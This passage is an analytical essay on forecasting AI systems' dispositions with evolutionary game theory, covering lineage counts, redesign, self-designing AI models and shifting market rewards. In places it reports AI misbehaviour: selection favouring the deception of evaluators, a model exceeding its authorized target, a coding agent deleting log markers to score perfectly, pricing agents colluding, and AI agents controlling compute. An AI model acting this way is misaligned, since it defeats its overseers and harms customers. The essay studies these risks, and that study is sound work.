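The effect also appears in the output game. Apesteguia and colleagues gave one of the three firms a fixed bonus of 50 points per round. Suppose all three make 40 units and this firm drops to 39. The price rises to 1, and the firm earns 89 with its bonus while the others earn 40. The others copy the cut, although it was a mistake and the firm leads only because of its bonus. Apesteguia and colleagues prove that with any such cost difference, however small, the market can drift to any uniform output if firms can adjust in fine enough steps. In simulations, profits rose by more than 35 per cent.

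The students did not behave that way. Average output in groups with a favoured firm was 34.7, hardly different from 34.1, and profits were no higher. People who could watch their rivals competed hard regardless of who had the bonus. This is some evidence that people don't carelessly copy a leader's quirks, though the bonus was small next to the 900 points at stake in equilibrium. AI also differs from the experiment because a lineage that outgrows its rivals spreads its dispositions even if nobody copies them.

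A trait could plausibly spread because its developer's computing power grows faster than its rivals'. Josh You of the research group Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, while OpenAI's spending grows threefold a year. If Anthropic's spending kept growing fourfold and OpenAI's threefold, Anthropic's would gain a third on OpenAI's each year, or about 10 per cent per four-month generation. If model use grew in step, anything characteristic of Claude, Anthropic's model family, would spread as fast as the 10 per cent fitter type in the table above, even if customers didn't prefer it. Causation could also run the other way, since a company can afford more computing power when people like its models, perhaps because of the models' dispositions.

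With so few lineages, it is hard to tell whether the market rewards a disposition or the leading lineage has it by chance. Suppose a researcher measures twenty dispositions in five lineages, and none of the dispositions is related to success. The leading lineage will still score highest on about four of them by chance, and the researcher could think of a reason why the market rewards each one.

### Counting the lineages

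The number of developers to use in these formulas depends on which companies count as frontier developers. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked leading models on nine demanding tests in late October. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places overall, with scores up to 58, and Google's best model followed at 50. Five developers led at least one test: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes Kimi. The best models with published weights, from the DeepSeek and GLM families, scored 32.

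Three weeks later, the order near the top had changed. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, just ahead of a new Google model. A strict count therefore gives three frontier lineages, and a looser one gives five. Including the developers of the strongest open-weight models brings the total to about seven. Chance matters a great deal with so few lineages, and mergers could leave even fewer.

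Five lineages may provide fewer than five independent trials of a disposition, because developers can train on the outputs of a rival's model (distillation), buy data from the same suppliers and hire one another's staff. If the lineages' dispositions have an average correlation of c, the average over N lineages is only as reliable as an average over N/(1 + (N − 1)c) independent ones. With five lineages and a correlation of 0.3, chosen only for illustration, that is 2.3 independent lineages. If all five turn out to be flattering, this may reflect one shared source of training data and provide very little evidence about what competition rewards.

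Each leading developer also adds variety by selling several models, which can differ a lot. OpenAI tested whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what it had permission to do. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorized target 48 per cent of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. One developer produced two very different dispositions within a short time, and if it offers both models, customers can choose between them. But both come from the same managers, data and scoring methods, and a decision by the company's leaders can change every model it makes. The two models therefore count as separate lineages only for traits that differ between them.

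Published weights allow for far more variation, because anyone can fine-tune them. Among the fine-tuned derivatives, a trait that is easy to change, such as how often a model refuses, may face something close to selection in a large population. But the derivatives share most of what they inherit from the original model. They also trail the frontier by 26 points on Artificial Analysis's October scale, so a trait that spreads among them won't necessarily spread among the leading models.

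### Do billions of copies make the population large?

One could object that we should count AI agents rather than companies. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarises an estimate that up to nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models. In a population that size, selection should eliminate a disposition with even a tiny disadvantage.

Selection acts on differences between agents, so it can't act on identical copies of one model. When training has built a disposition into the weights, the competitors are therefore the models, and there are only a few of those. But because so many people use the copies, the whims of individual customers average out, and their combined choices give a quite precise measure of each model's appeal.

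Luck that affects a whole lineage does not average out across its copies, whether there are two thousand or two billion. Suppose two lineages start at equal size, and one has a disposition that raises the logarithm of its size relative to the other by 0.1 per generation. Suppose also that events affecting an entire lineage, such as a failed training run or a scandal, shift that logarithm up or down at random each generation, with a standard deviation of 0.5. After nine generations (three years at four months each), the expected lead is 0.9, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The lineage with the advantage then has a 27 per cent chance of being behind. It would take about 100 generations for that chance to fall to 2 per cent.

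The objection is much stronger for agents' instructions, tools and stored memories, because every agent is a separate trial if successful agents pass these on. In that case, someone could reasonably use the large-population equations to predict how agents built on a single model will come to write their own instructions. But all these agents would still share that model's weights, and with them whatever values its training happened to produce.

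## Account for redesign and foresight

In the models so far, a new type arrives in small numbers and comes from a list the modeller wrote in advance. Wild populations roughly fit that description because mutations are rare and most change little. But an AI developer can change every copy of a product in one update, and can give it a behaviour the modeller did not list.

Either redesign or foresight can undo a stability result. In the ten-round game, defection is stable against tit-for-tat newcomers only while they make up less than 5.6 per cent of agents. A developer that runs a tenth of all agents can switch them to tit-for-tat overnight. That puts tit-for-tat above the threshold, so the rest of the population starts cooperating too.

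New designs can make a stable strategy unstable. Suppose a developer builds an agent that carries a recognisable mark and always helps other agents with the mark, but never helps anyone else. It earns 0 against defectors, as they do against each other, but two marked agents earn 20 each. Defection now fails Maynard Smith's second condition, and the marked agents can spread from any starting share. Evolution would rarely produce them by accident, since the mark and the habit of helping those who have it are useless separately, but a programmer can write both at once. The marked agents aren't stable either, because another developer can put the mark on a defector, which then earns 30 from each marked helper it meets.

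Redesign also weakens inheritance. Its effect appears in the Price equation's term for changes during copying, which can be large when engineers rewrite a successor.

### Designs that form a tree

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models evolution with large, deliberate changes. It starts with biological evolution, where changes are small and random. A population then settles into a steady mixture, in which selection raises fitness and mutation lowers it, and it doesn't always settle on the highest fitness peak. Suppose two inherited traits determine fitness, and one peak has a height of 10 and a width equal to the size of a typical mutation. By Harris's formula, a lineage on that peak grows by a factor of about 3.8 per generation, because many of its offspring have lower fitness. A lineage on a peak half as high but ten times as wide grows by a factor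 of 4.5.

AI systems that design their successors never reach such a mixture in Harris's model, because designs never repeat. A terabyte of memory can hold any one of about 10 to the power of 2.4 trillion different programs. Each program proposes successors with certain probabilities, and those propose successors of their own, so the designs form a branching tree. People cannot control what a program proposes, but they do control its fitness, which in this model is the computing power they give to its successors.

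Let Z(s) be the total amount of a program's descendants after s generations, starting from one unit of the program. Its lineage exponent is

g = lim Z(s)^(1/s) as s → ∞

A program's exponent is the average factor by which its lineage multiplies per generation in the very long run. It can differ sharply from the program's own fitness. Suppose program A has fitness 3 and all its descendants have fitness 1, while program B has fitness 1 and all its descendants have fitness 1.5. Starting from equal sizes, A's lineage is three times the size of B's after one generation. After four generations B's is larger, at 3.4 units against 3, and its lead then grows without limit. A's exponent is 1 and B's is 1.5. Harris proves that when one group of designs has a higher exponent than all the others, it takes over, so a forecaster who measured only current fitness would wrongly pick A.

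The basic model doesn't guarantee that fitness rises. If every program proposes a single successor slightly worse than itself, people have no alternatives to choose from, and fitness can fall to zero. Harris finds it counter-intuitive that a capable system would design worse successors, but adds that a temporarily weaker design may be a necessary step to a better one.

To guarantee progress, he also assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every design has at least some fixed chance of producing a locked copy, which keeps the same fitness and only ever copies itself. Average fitness then converges to the highest reachable value. Without locked copies, a good design can vanish because its successors replace it and may all be worse. Locked copies preserve the best design so far, and they outgrow everything weaker.

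AI developers can keep locked copies in the sense that they can store old weights exactly, but a stored chatbot would probably lose fitness as customers compare it with newer ones. The theorem also doesn't limit how long the search for the best reachable design may take. And it concerns only fitness, so if an honest design and a dishonest one earned the same computing power, either could fill the population.

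Both assumptions matter. If fitness has no upper limit and designs lock only 1 per cent of their successors, systems with zero fitness can make up almost 99 per cent of the population at any time, even as average fitness grows without bound. If fitness has a limit, the share of unfit designs shrinks towards zero but may never reach it, and even a small share matters if a single bad system could cause a catastrophe.

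### When deception earns computing power

Harris then splits fitness into a part from real ability and a part from deceiving the people who evaluate the system. He assumes that the two parts add together and that successors inherit them independently. Under the locking assumptions, selection maximises both. If ability can contribute up to 10 points and deception up to 3, the population ends at 13 points, and its systems are as deceptive as they can be.

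This resembles Ely and Szentes's result about over-reproducing software, which also spreads because people cannot see it clearly. But Harris's version depends on his independence assumption. If each point gained by deception reduced ability by more than a point, the fittest design would not deceive.

Harris's remedy is to allocate computing power by objective tests, such as performance on a computational task, instead of human judgement. He accepts that systems may still exploit flaws in the tests, but selection would no longer favour deceiving people in particular. This is easier to apply to coding than to honesty. Nobody has an objective test of whether an adviser would tell a client something unwelcome, so a developer that followed his proposal strictly would stop selecting for that trait.

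The model also leaves out most of what the two forecasts are about. Its lineages do not communicate, form coalitions or respond to one another, and its systems do not adjust to the people who evaluate them. A design's fitness never depends on what its competitors do, so the model cannot represent tit-for-tat, spite or Millidge's moral emotions. The tree also excludes merging, which developers already do. Because the model tracks average shares, it leaves out chance as well.

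### Selection, learning and search

Harris shows where redesign might lead but not how fast. Lo and Zhao estimate the speed in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, which also supplied the 145-generation simulation. In their model, individuals choose between two actions, and only one succeeds in each generation, the same one for everyone. If the first action succeeds in 70 per cent of generations, a lineage grows fastest when 70 per cent of its members choose it. A lineage that always chose the likelier action would die out the first time that action failed.

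Suppose conditions change, so that the best share moves from 0.5 to 0.7, and one individual in 10,000 already behaves in the new way. Everyone else loses growth, and Lo and Zhao define the adaptation rate as the long-run exponential rate at which the population's lost growth shrinks. They compare three cases:

- **Selection alone.** The well-adapted lineage outgrows the rest by 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.5), or 0.082 per generation. The adaptation rate is twice that, because lost growth is roughly proportional to the square of the distance from the best behaviour.
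- **Inherited learning.** The others also close a fixed fraction of the gap in each generation and pass the improvement on. If the fraction is 0.3, the rate is −2 ln(1 − 0.3).
- **Self-directed search.** Before learning, each agent also makes several variants of itself, each of which closes a random part of the gap, and keeps the best. In the easiest setting, where a single variant could close the whole gap, four variants add 2(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) to the rate.

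| How the population adapts | Adaptation rate per generation | Generations until 1% of the lost growth remains |
|---|---|---|
| Selection alone | 0.16 | about 140 |
| Selection and inherited learning | 0.71 | 7 |
| Selection, learning and search | 4.9 | 1 or 2 |

At four months per generation, selection alone takes about 47 years, learning a little over two years, and search less than a year. Selection is slow mostly because the rare lineage that was right from the start has to multiply. Learning and search don't need such a lineage, because the other lineages can improve themselves.

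Search helps much less on hard problems. If a variant can close at most half of the gap, the rate cannot exceed 2.1, however many variants an agent makes. If a variant can close at most a tenth, the rate cannot exceed 0.92. Lo and Zhao also assume that every variant moves in the right direction and that an evaluator always identifies the best one. Mathematics comes close to meeting these assumptions. They cite OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, for which about 10,000 agents searched for 88 hours and then spent 17 hours formalising and checking the result in Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

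Few dispositions have a checker like that, so Lo and Zhao consider an evaluator that rewards the wrong behaviour. Suppose the best share is still 0.7 but the evaluator rewards 0.8. The agents approach 0.8 at the same rate of 4.9, and their scores improve throughout. At 0.8 they lose 0.028 in growth per generation, about a third of what they lost before adapting. More variants only get them there sooner. Selection can still correct the error if some lineage stayed at 0.7, but a lineage that starts as one individual in 10,000 needs about 330 generations to reach half the population, or 110 years at four months per generation.

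A small, real example comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its developers used markers in the logs to track whether its coding agents made up tool results, and one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers.

When redesign is this much faster than selection, a forecaster learns more from what evaluators reward than from what would eventually survive competition. Within a few releases, a developer that trains chatbots on user ratings could move them close to whatever pleases raters, even if customers would abandon such chatbots over the following decade.

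### Reaching an equilibrium by reasoning

A defender of stability analysis can reply that intelligent agents don't need generations to reach an equilibrium. They can work out what the others will do, recognize that the others are reasoning the same way, and play the equilibrium from the start. In "Modeling Rational Players" (1987, 1988), the economist Ken Binmore called equilibrium reached by such reasoning "eductive" and equilibrium reached through trial, error and imitation "evolutive". If AI agents can reach equilibrium by reasoning, it hardly matters that AI competition is short and has few competitors.

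Reasoning alone often can't narrow a firm's choices to a single output, as the output game shows. With two firms, neither would make more than 60 units, the best choice when the rival makes nothing. Knowing this, neither would make fewer than 30, the best reply to 60. So neither would make more than 45, and the argument continues until only 40 remains. With three firms, the argument stops after the first step. The other two might make 60 each, and the third would then do best to make nothing, so any output from 0 to 60 remains defensible.

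To reach the three-firm equilibrium of 30 each, firms must also predict one another correctly. In 1995 Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger proved that three or more players will do so if they know the payoffs and one another's rationality, start from the same prior beliefs, and have common knowledge of what each expects the others to do. Copies of a single model might come close to meeting these conditions because they reason alike. Agents from rival developers, with secret instructions, would find it much harder.

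Even players who meet these conditions may have several equilibria to choose from. In the tit-for-tat game, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, and a player who reasons perfectly still needs to know which one the others expect. Agents that can communicate could agree on the better one, which is an advantage over blind selection. But the prediction then depends on that agreement, or on the history behind their expectations, rather than on stability analysis alone.

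Reasoning can also lead to different outcomes than selection does. In the three-firm game, firms that reason would each make 30 units, whereas firms that imitate would each make 40. In a game that both players know will last exactly ten rounds, two tit-for-tat players earn 20 each. Two perfect reasoners each see that the other will defect in round ten, which removes any reason to cooperate in round nine, and so on back to the first round, so both earn 0. Millidge's point about limited computation also applies here, but the limit would help, since agents unable to do the calculation would do better.

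If buyers or regulators foresee that deceptive agents would win a market, they can change its terms before that happens, so a correct warning may prevent the outcome it predicts.

Using equilibria to forecast values has a more basic problem. To work out an equilibrium, a player needs to know how much everyone values each outcome, so the calculation starts from the agents' goals and predicts what agents with those goals will do. If an agent cooperates because it has calculated that cooperation serves its goals, its cooperation doesn't show whether it cares about its partners.

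An exception arises if agents can inspect each other's dispositions and rewrite their own. In the game of ten known rounds, two calculating agents earn nothing, but if each could see that the other was sincerely committed to conditional cooperation, both would earn 20. A calculating agent would then do better to stop calculating. The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that human emotions work somewhat like this, because people offer more to partners whose honesty they can see. The argument holds only if dispositions are visible and hard to fake. It doesn't require values, because a fixed rule that both sides can check would work just as well.

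### How much of the redesign AI does now

How well Harris's model fits depends on how far AI systems already design their successors, which varies by task. Epoch AI divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates how far current systems automate each one.

AI does best where a computer can check the answer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports results from the evaluator METR, which gives models tasks that people have also completed and scores each task by how long people took. In METR's original results, the length of tasks leading models could complete doubled every four months. The update adds much longer tasks and found some capabilities still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

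Models do worse when success is hard to check. When METR had them score philosophical arguments, they did worse than people. In the two case studies in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

Estimates of the overall effect disagree. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of the informative parts. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the speed-up. Davidson (2026) points out in *Updates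 from METR report* that some of the gain came from progress becoming easier, for instance through reinforcement learning, in which developers train models by rewarding successful attempts.

Google's statements differ on how much AI is speeding up AI research. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the company's October safety report, found no significant end-to-end acceleration, although AI was automating some components, with people still involved. On 29 November, however, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the latest models' quality and quick release. According to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026), that help includes designing architectures, generating training data and debugging, and Kavukcuoglu did not say the process runs by itself. Both statements could be true if AI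 speeds up many steps while people's decisions still set the overall pace.

The gap between models' ability to search for designs and their ability to evaluate them matters more for values than the exact speed-up. METR also asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and according to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models can therefore search quickly for designs that score well, but they cannot yet be relied on to notice when a test rewards the wrong behaviour.

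Human control over computing power, which Harris takes for granted, may weaken sooner. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that AI agents already control part of the computing resources Google uses to develop the next Gemini models. If such agents also chose which successors received those resources, people would no longer fully determine a design's fitness, and it could spread by appealing to other AI systems.

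## Test whether the rewards stay the same long enough

Fast redesign can keep AI systems close to whatever people currently reward, so a forecast for three years ahead depends on what people will reward then. A stable outcome is a good prediction only if rewards change more slowly than the population adapts to them.

### Three speeds of change

Suppose a market favours one of two dispositions, A and B, and switches between them at regular intervals. The favoured disposition has a selection strength of 0.92, so by the log-odds rule it goes from 1 to 99 per cent of systems in ten generations. Some developer always keeps the other in use, so neither falls below 1 per cent.

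| Market reverses every | In years, at four months per generation | Average share of the currently favoured disposition |
|---|---|---|
| 40 generations | 13 | 87% |
| 20 generations | 6.7 | 75% |
| 10 generations | 3.3 | 50% |
| 2 generations | 0.7 | 50% |

Stability analysis predicts a 99 per cent share for the favoured disposition. In the top row, this prediction is right for 30 of every 40 generations. When the market reverses every ten generations, the favoured disposition reaches 99 per cent just as the market reverses again. In that case it is in the majority only half the time, so the analysis predicts the majority no better than chance.

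In the bottom row, each reversal undoes the gain before it. A disposition that starts at 50 per cent swings between 50 and 86 per cent, and one that starts at 5 per cent swings between 5 and 25 per cent, for as long as the reversals continue. In the long run, only the average reward moves the population. If the market favoured A in three generations out of every five, A would still go from 1 to 99 per cent, but it would take about 50 generations, or 17 years.

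Redesign changes which row of the table applies. In Lo and Zhao's illustration, agents that searched for better versions of themselves reached the new best behaviour in one or two generations, so they could easily follow a market that reverses every ten generations. *The Theory of Strategic Evolution* states a more general result that a population tracks a moving equilibrium if conditions drift slowly enough. The equilibrium for today's rewards would then describe today's systems well, but predicting systems five years from now would still require predicting their rewards.

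Rewards can also drift without reversing. Biologists often picture fitness as a landscape in which populations climb towards peaks. In 2009 Ville Mustonen and Michael Lässig described a shift "from fitness landscapes to seascapes", where the peaks move. In one model in *Adaptive evolution of molecular phenotypes* (2014), the best value of a trait drifts randomly around a long-run average, and the population's average trait follows that best value.

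A population that adapts to a moving optimum lags behind it. Suppose customers want chatbots to be 3 points franker with each release, and developers close 30 per cent of the gap each time. The gap settles at 10 points before each release and 7 points after it, so the chatbots keep getting franker but don't catch up while customers' wishes keep changing.

### The Red Queen

In 1973, the biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed the best-known theory of endlessly changing rewards. He founded a journal to publish the paper after several leading ones rejected it (Solé, 2022, *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen's "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973)*). He had found that within most groups in the fossil record, a species' chance of dying out did not depend on how long it had existed. If that chance is λ per million years, half of any set of species is gone after ln 2/λ million years, and half of the rest after another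 ln 2/λ million years.

This was surprising, because species that had adapted for longer should have been less likely to go extinct. Van Valen proposed that each species' environment consists largely of other species, which also adapt. When prey become faster, their predators have to improve too, so no species gets permanently safer. He named the idea after Lewis Carroll's Red Queen, who tells Alice that she must run just to stay where she is.

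In *Survivorship Bias Explains Age-Dependent Extinction in Fossil Genera*, Tikhonov, Sneppen and colleagues (2026) found in fossil data that older groups of marine species survived extinction events more often than younger ones, which contradicts the law of constant extinction. Their explanation comes from a model that reproduces this difference without assuming that any group became tougher. In the model, each group has a fixed toughness and some luck at each event, and the weakest die first.

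Suppose 100 fragile product lines each have a 50 per cent chance of failing per year, and 100 tough ones each have a 10 per cent chance. The overall failure rate in the first year is 30 per cent. After three years, about 12 fragile and 73 tough lines remain, and the rate has fallen to 16 per cent, although no product line has changed. An AI disposition that has survived several scandals and price wars is therefore probably sturdier than a new one, even if competition has not improved it.

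Even if the law fails, the Red Queen explanation may hold. Johnson (2025), in *Curve-fitting alone cannot validate neutral theory*, points out that the explanation is compatible with young species dying out faster, for example because they live in fewer places. The best direct evidence comes from shorter timescales. Solé cites experiments in which water fleas and a bacterium that infects them kept adapting to each other. Over longer periods, changes in climate and geology may matter more, a view biologists call the Court Jester model.

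Van Valen's work therefore supports the claim that competing AI systems that adapt to one another can keep changing indefinitely, even if nothing outside them changes. It does not show that they must, and fossil extinction rates can't be used to estimate how quickly the rewards for honesty or flattery will change.

### Fixed payoffs that never settle

Competition can fail to settle even when the payoffs never change. Suppose three kinds of AI agent compete as in rock-paper-scissors. Cheating agents beat trusting ones, checking agents beat cheating ones, and trusting agents beat checking ones because they don't spend resources on checking. The mixture with a third of each is a Nash equilibrium, but the population may never reach it.

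Suppose a win is worth w, a loss costs l, and a tie is worth nothing. If x, y and z are the three shares, the replicator equation gives

d ln(xyz)/dt = (w − l)(1 − 3(xy + yz + zx))

The last bracket is zero at the even mixture and positive everywhere else. If a win adds more to an agent's payoff than a loss subtracts, the product of the shares rises until the population reaches the even mixture. If a loss subtracts more, the product falls, and each type in turn comes closer to taking over. If the two amounts are equal, the product stays constant and the population circles forever. In that case, a population that starts with 60 per cent cheats and 20 per cent of each other type will later have 60 per cent checkers, then 60 per cent trusting agents, and then 60 per cent cheats again.

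If each point of payoff adds 0.5 to the growth rate per generation, a small cycle around the even mixture takes about 22 generations, or a little over seven years if a generation lasts four months. A three-year record would cover less than half a cycle, so one disposition could easily appear to be steadily taking over. Similar cycles appear in the host-parasite model in *Red Queen dynamics in multi-host and multi-parasite interaction system*, where each type in turn becomes the most common.

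Releases also come in steps, whereas the replicator equation assumes continuous change. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2025), in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, studied three step-by-step models that all approach the replicator equation as the steps shrink. With larger steps, the models can behave very differently from one another, even in simple games with two strategies.

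For example, the stable mixture in the earlier game has 60 per cent A players. The population settles there if each point of payoff adds 1 to the logarithmic growth rate per release. If each point adds 2, every release overshoots the stable mixture, and A's share ends up alternating between 89 and 31 per cent. That is extremely strong selection, but something similar could happen if all developers copied last season's most profitable disposition at once.

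### What the impossibility theorem proves

Players may never reach an equilibrium, although defenders of equilibrium forecasts often say they eventually will. *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) proved that in some games, no rule for updating strategies brings players to the set of Nash equilibria from every starting point. The result covers every rule that is continuous and deterministic and leaves players where they are once they reach an equilibrium.

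Their game is a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which the equilibria form a closed loop. If a rule carried the players steadily onto this loop from every starting point, it would squeeze the space of all strategies, which has no hole, into a thin band around the loop, which has one. Continuous movement of this kind cannot create a hole, so no such rule exists.

The theorem shows that there is at least one game in which no rule always converges. A particular rule may still converge in a particular game, as the replicator equation does in the tit-for-tat game. The loop of equilibria also depends on a numerical coincidence in the payoffs, and almost any small change to the payoffs breaks the loop into separate points. For games without such coincidences, Milionis and colleagues give a rule that always converges, which is to pick one equilibrium and move straight towards it. But someone has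 to find that equilibrium first, which may take impractically long in a large game.

Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) suspect in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that the real obstacle is this computation. They conjecture that no rule with easily calculated steps can reach equilibrium in every game, unless a class of problems that computer scientists believe to be hard turns out to be easy. They have proved this only for certain kinds of rule. The theorem also does not cover rules that include chance events, such as the accidental switches among the five developers.

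Many games do settle into an equilibrium. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) considers games with many players, few options each, and at least one equilibrium in which nobody randomises. In all but an exponentially small fraction of these games, players reach such an equilibrium if they sometimes stay put and otherwise switch to their best reply. But AI has only a handful of leading developers, and their game is not drawn at random. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) lists work showing that the replicator equation can behave chaotically even with two players. So a forecaster has to show that the particular game converges, given how developers change their systems.

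### When AI systems change their own rewards

AI systems also change the conditions that determine their success. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue that developers train AI as if the world will stay as it was in the training data, although people, institutions and other algorithms respond once a system is in use. In one of their imagined cases, booking agents reserve restaurant tables they may not need, the restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and fully booked restaurants still end up with empty tables.

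Trivedi and colleagues call such optimisation self-undermining. The more aggressively a system exploits a pattern, the more reason others have to change their behaviour, which destroys the pattern. In selection terms, a disposition's success reduces its reward. For example, if cheating agents become common, customers may start demanding proof of identity, and cheating may no longer be rewarded.

They also reject the claim that competition will produce cooperation on its own. Their conditions for cooperation are very similar to Millidge's, but they add that selection needs time to work before the damage builds up. They think AI often fails to meet these conditions, because agents may be anonymous and their owners can retrain them or hide behind shell companies. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how often the conditions will hold.

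However, their own evidence suggests that feedback does not always prevent a stable outcome. They cite experiments in which language models that set prices for competing sellers ended up charging above competitive levels, without being instructed to collude. Those agents learned to cooperate with each other at the customers' expense.

Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, analyze a feedback that operates through people. In their model, randomly matched people play a prisoner's dilemma once through AI agents. Some people are selfish, while others are conditional cooperators, who gladly cooperate if they expect the other side to. Each person can use either an ordinary AI or a "moral" AI that cannot defect. People can see which AI the other side chose, but not which kind of person they are facing.

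In their example, mutual cooperation pays each player 3 and mutual defection pays each 1. A defector who meets a cooperator gets 5, and the cooperator gets nothing. Conditional cooperators also enjoy mutual cooperation for its own sake, which adds 3 points of satisfaction but no money. Without AI, they cooperate only if they make up at least half the population. With the moral AI, some of them cooperate whenever they make up more than a sixth.

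If conditional cooperators make up 40 per cent of the population, seven in ten of them choose the moral AI, while selfish people never do. Conditional cooperators then earn 1.31 on average and selfish people earn 2.12, compared with 1 for everyone without AI. The moral AI makes both groups richer, but it helps selfish people more because they can exploit users whose agents can't defect. If the preferences that earn more money spread, conditional cooperators decline towards a sixth of the population, and by then nobody uses the moral AI.

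Ao and Wu assume that people choose their AI quickly while preferences change slowly, so the rewards also change slowly. At every moment the equilibrium correctly describes how many people use the moral AI, but that number gradually falls to zero. The model doesn't give a time scale, but the decline might take decades, since human preferences have to spread through upbringing or imitation.

The result also depends on people having to deal with whomever they meet. If they can refuse, there is an equilibrium in which everyone uses the moral AI and turns away anyone who doesn't. Both groups then earn 3, and selection no longer favours selfishness, though it still does in other equilibria, so the outcome could depend on where a society starts. The decline of conditional cooperators is also limited if people can't always recognise the other side's AI. If they recognise it only half the time, the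 decline stops at a third of the population.

### An arms race between AI-written programs

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when AI-written programs have to keep beating new opponents. The researchers used Core War, a 1984 programming game in which small programs called warriors share one simulated computer and try to crash each other. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote and modified the warriors. In each round, the researchers evolved a new warrior to beat the champions of earlier rounds. They ran this 96 times from different starting warriors and measured each champion against 317 human-written warriors it had not trained against.

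For comparison, the researchers first evolved separate warriors against 294 fixed human-written opponents. Together, these warriors beat or tied 96 per cent of the opponents, but on average each one did so against only 28 per cent. When the opponents changed from round to round, the champions became steadily better against human-written warriors they had not faced before.

Champions from different runs also came to perform more alike against each human warrior, though their code remained as varied as before. This convergence was so weak that Kumar and colleagues could detect it only by combining many runs, and their fitted trend implies that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

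When each new warrior trained only against the previous champion, the researchers found many groups of three in which each beat the next, as in rock-paper-scissors. Training against ten earlier champions cut these cycles by 77 per cent. A developer that runs safety tests only against the latest attack could similarly fix one weakness and reopen another. Keeping every old attack in the tests would be more like training against the ten earlier champions.

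Convergence was easier in the experiment than it would be in real competition. Old champions never changed or disappeared, so by the tenth round the newest opponent was only one of ten and conditions barely changed. The rules of Core War also stayed fixed, while laws and prices change. The warriors converged in performance but not in code, so the result gives some support to forecasts of how competing systems will behave, but none to forecasts of how they work internally.

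### How fast rewards change in AI

At least five things could change what the market rewards. The entries for attackers and tastes are rough guesses because both depend on how closely people watch AI systems.

| What changes | Pace | In four-month generations |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The length of tasks that leading models can complete doubles about every four months, on METR's measurements | One per doubling |
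| Prices | The price of a given level of performance fell 9 to 900 times a year, by an Epoch AI estimate of March 2025 | 2 to 10 times cheaper in each |
| Law | Four weeks for Italy's temporary block on ChatGPT in 2023; 40 months from the proposal of the EU's AI Act to its entry into force in 2024 | Less than one to ten |
| Attackers | Days or weeks once a method is public | Less than one |
| Users' tastes | Months to years | One to ten |

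Most of these changes happen faster than selection, which takes about nine generations to raise a disposition from 1 to 99 per cent of the population even when its selection strength is 1. But a change in conditions matters for the forecast only if it alters which disposition wins. For example, chatbots can become ten times cheaper without changing whether customers prefer flattery.

A fall in the price of computing could change which agents the market rewards. Suppose a careful agent checks its own work, which raises the cost of a task from $1 to $2 but avoids mistakes that would cost 50 cents on average. Careless agents win that market. If computing becomes four times cheaper, checking costs only 25 cents and careful agents win. At the slowest rate in the Epoch AI estimate, that would take less than eight months. A forecaster should therefore estimate how far each condition would have to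 move to change the winner, and how soon that could happen.

However, some rewards may outlast all of these changes. Customers wanted reliable products long before AI, and they will probably want them even if laws and prices change. The warriors provide some evidence for this, because skill against many kinds of opponent remained an advantage while the particular opponents changed.

A small, steady reward can also win in the end, but swings in fashion can hide its effect for years, as luck hid the small advantage in the earlier example of two lineages. Suppose reliability always adds 0.1 per generation to the log-odds, while flattery gains 1.84 over two generations and loses it over the next two. Those swings could easily hide the effect of the steady reward over three years, but not over 30.

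Even a permanent reward for reliability stops selecting among competitors once they are all about equally reliable. The behaviour it rewards is also fairly narrow, since an agent that carries out a fraudulent order without error is perfectly reliable for the customer who gave it.

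## Estimate whether the competition will end first

Even if rewards stay steady, they determine the outcome only if competition lasts until selection is complete. AI competition could end sooner if one developer or system became dominant, rivals merged, or governments and developers stopped it.

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance each year that competition ends. The chance that it lasts at least three years is then 0.8³, or 51 per cent, and the chance that it lasts at least ten is 11 per cent. By the log-odds rule, a disposition takes 9.2/s generations to spread from 1 to 99 per cent of systems. At four months per generation, that is about three years if s is 1, ten years if s is 0.3 and 31 years if s is 0.1.

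| Chance of ending, per year | Lasts 3 years (enough for s = 1) | Lasts 10 years (enough for s = 0.3) | Lasts 31 years (enough for s = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 60% | 20% |
| 20% | 51% | 11% | 0.1% |
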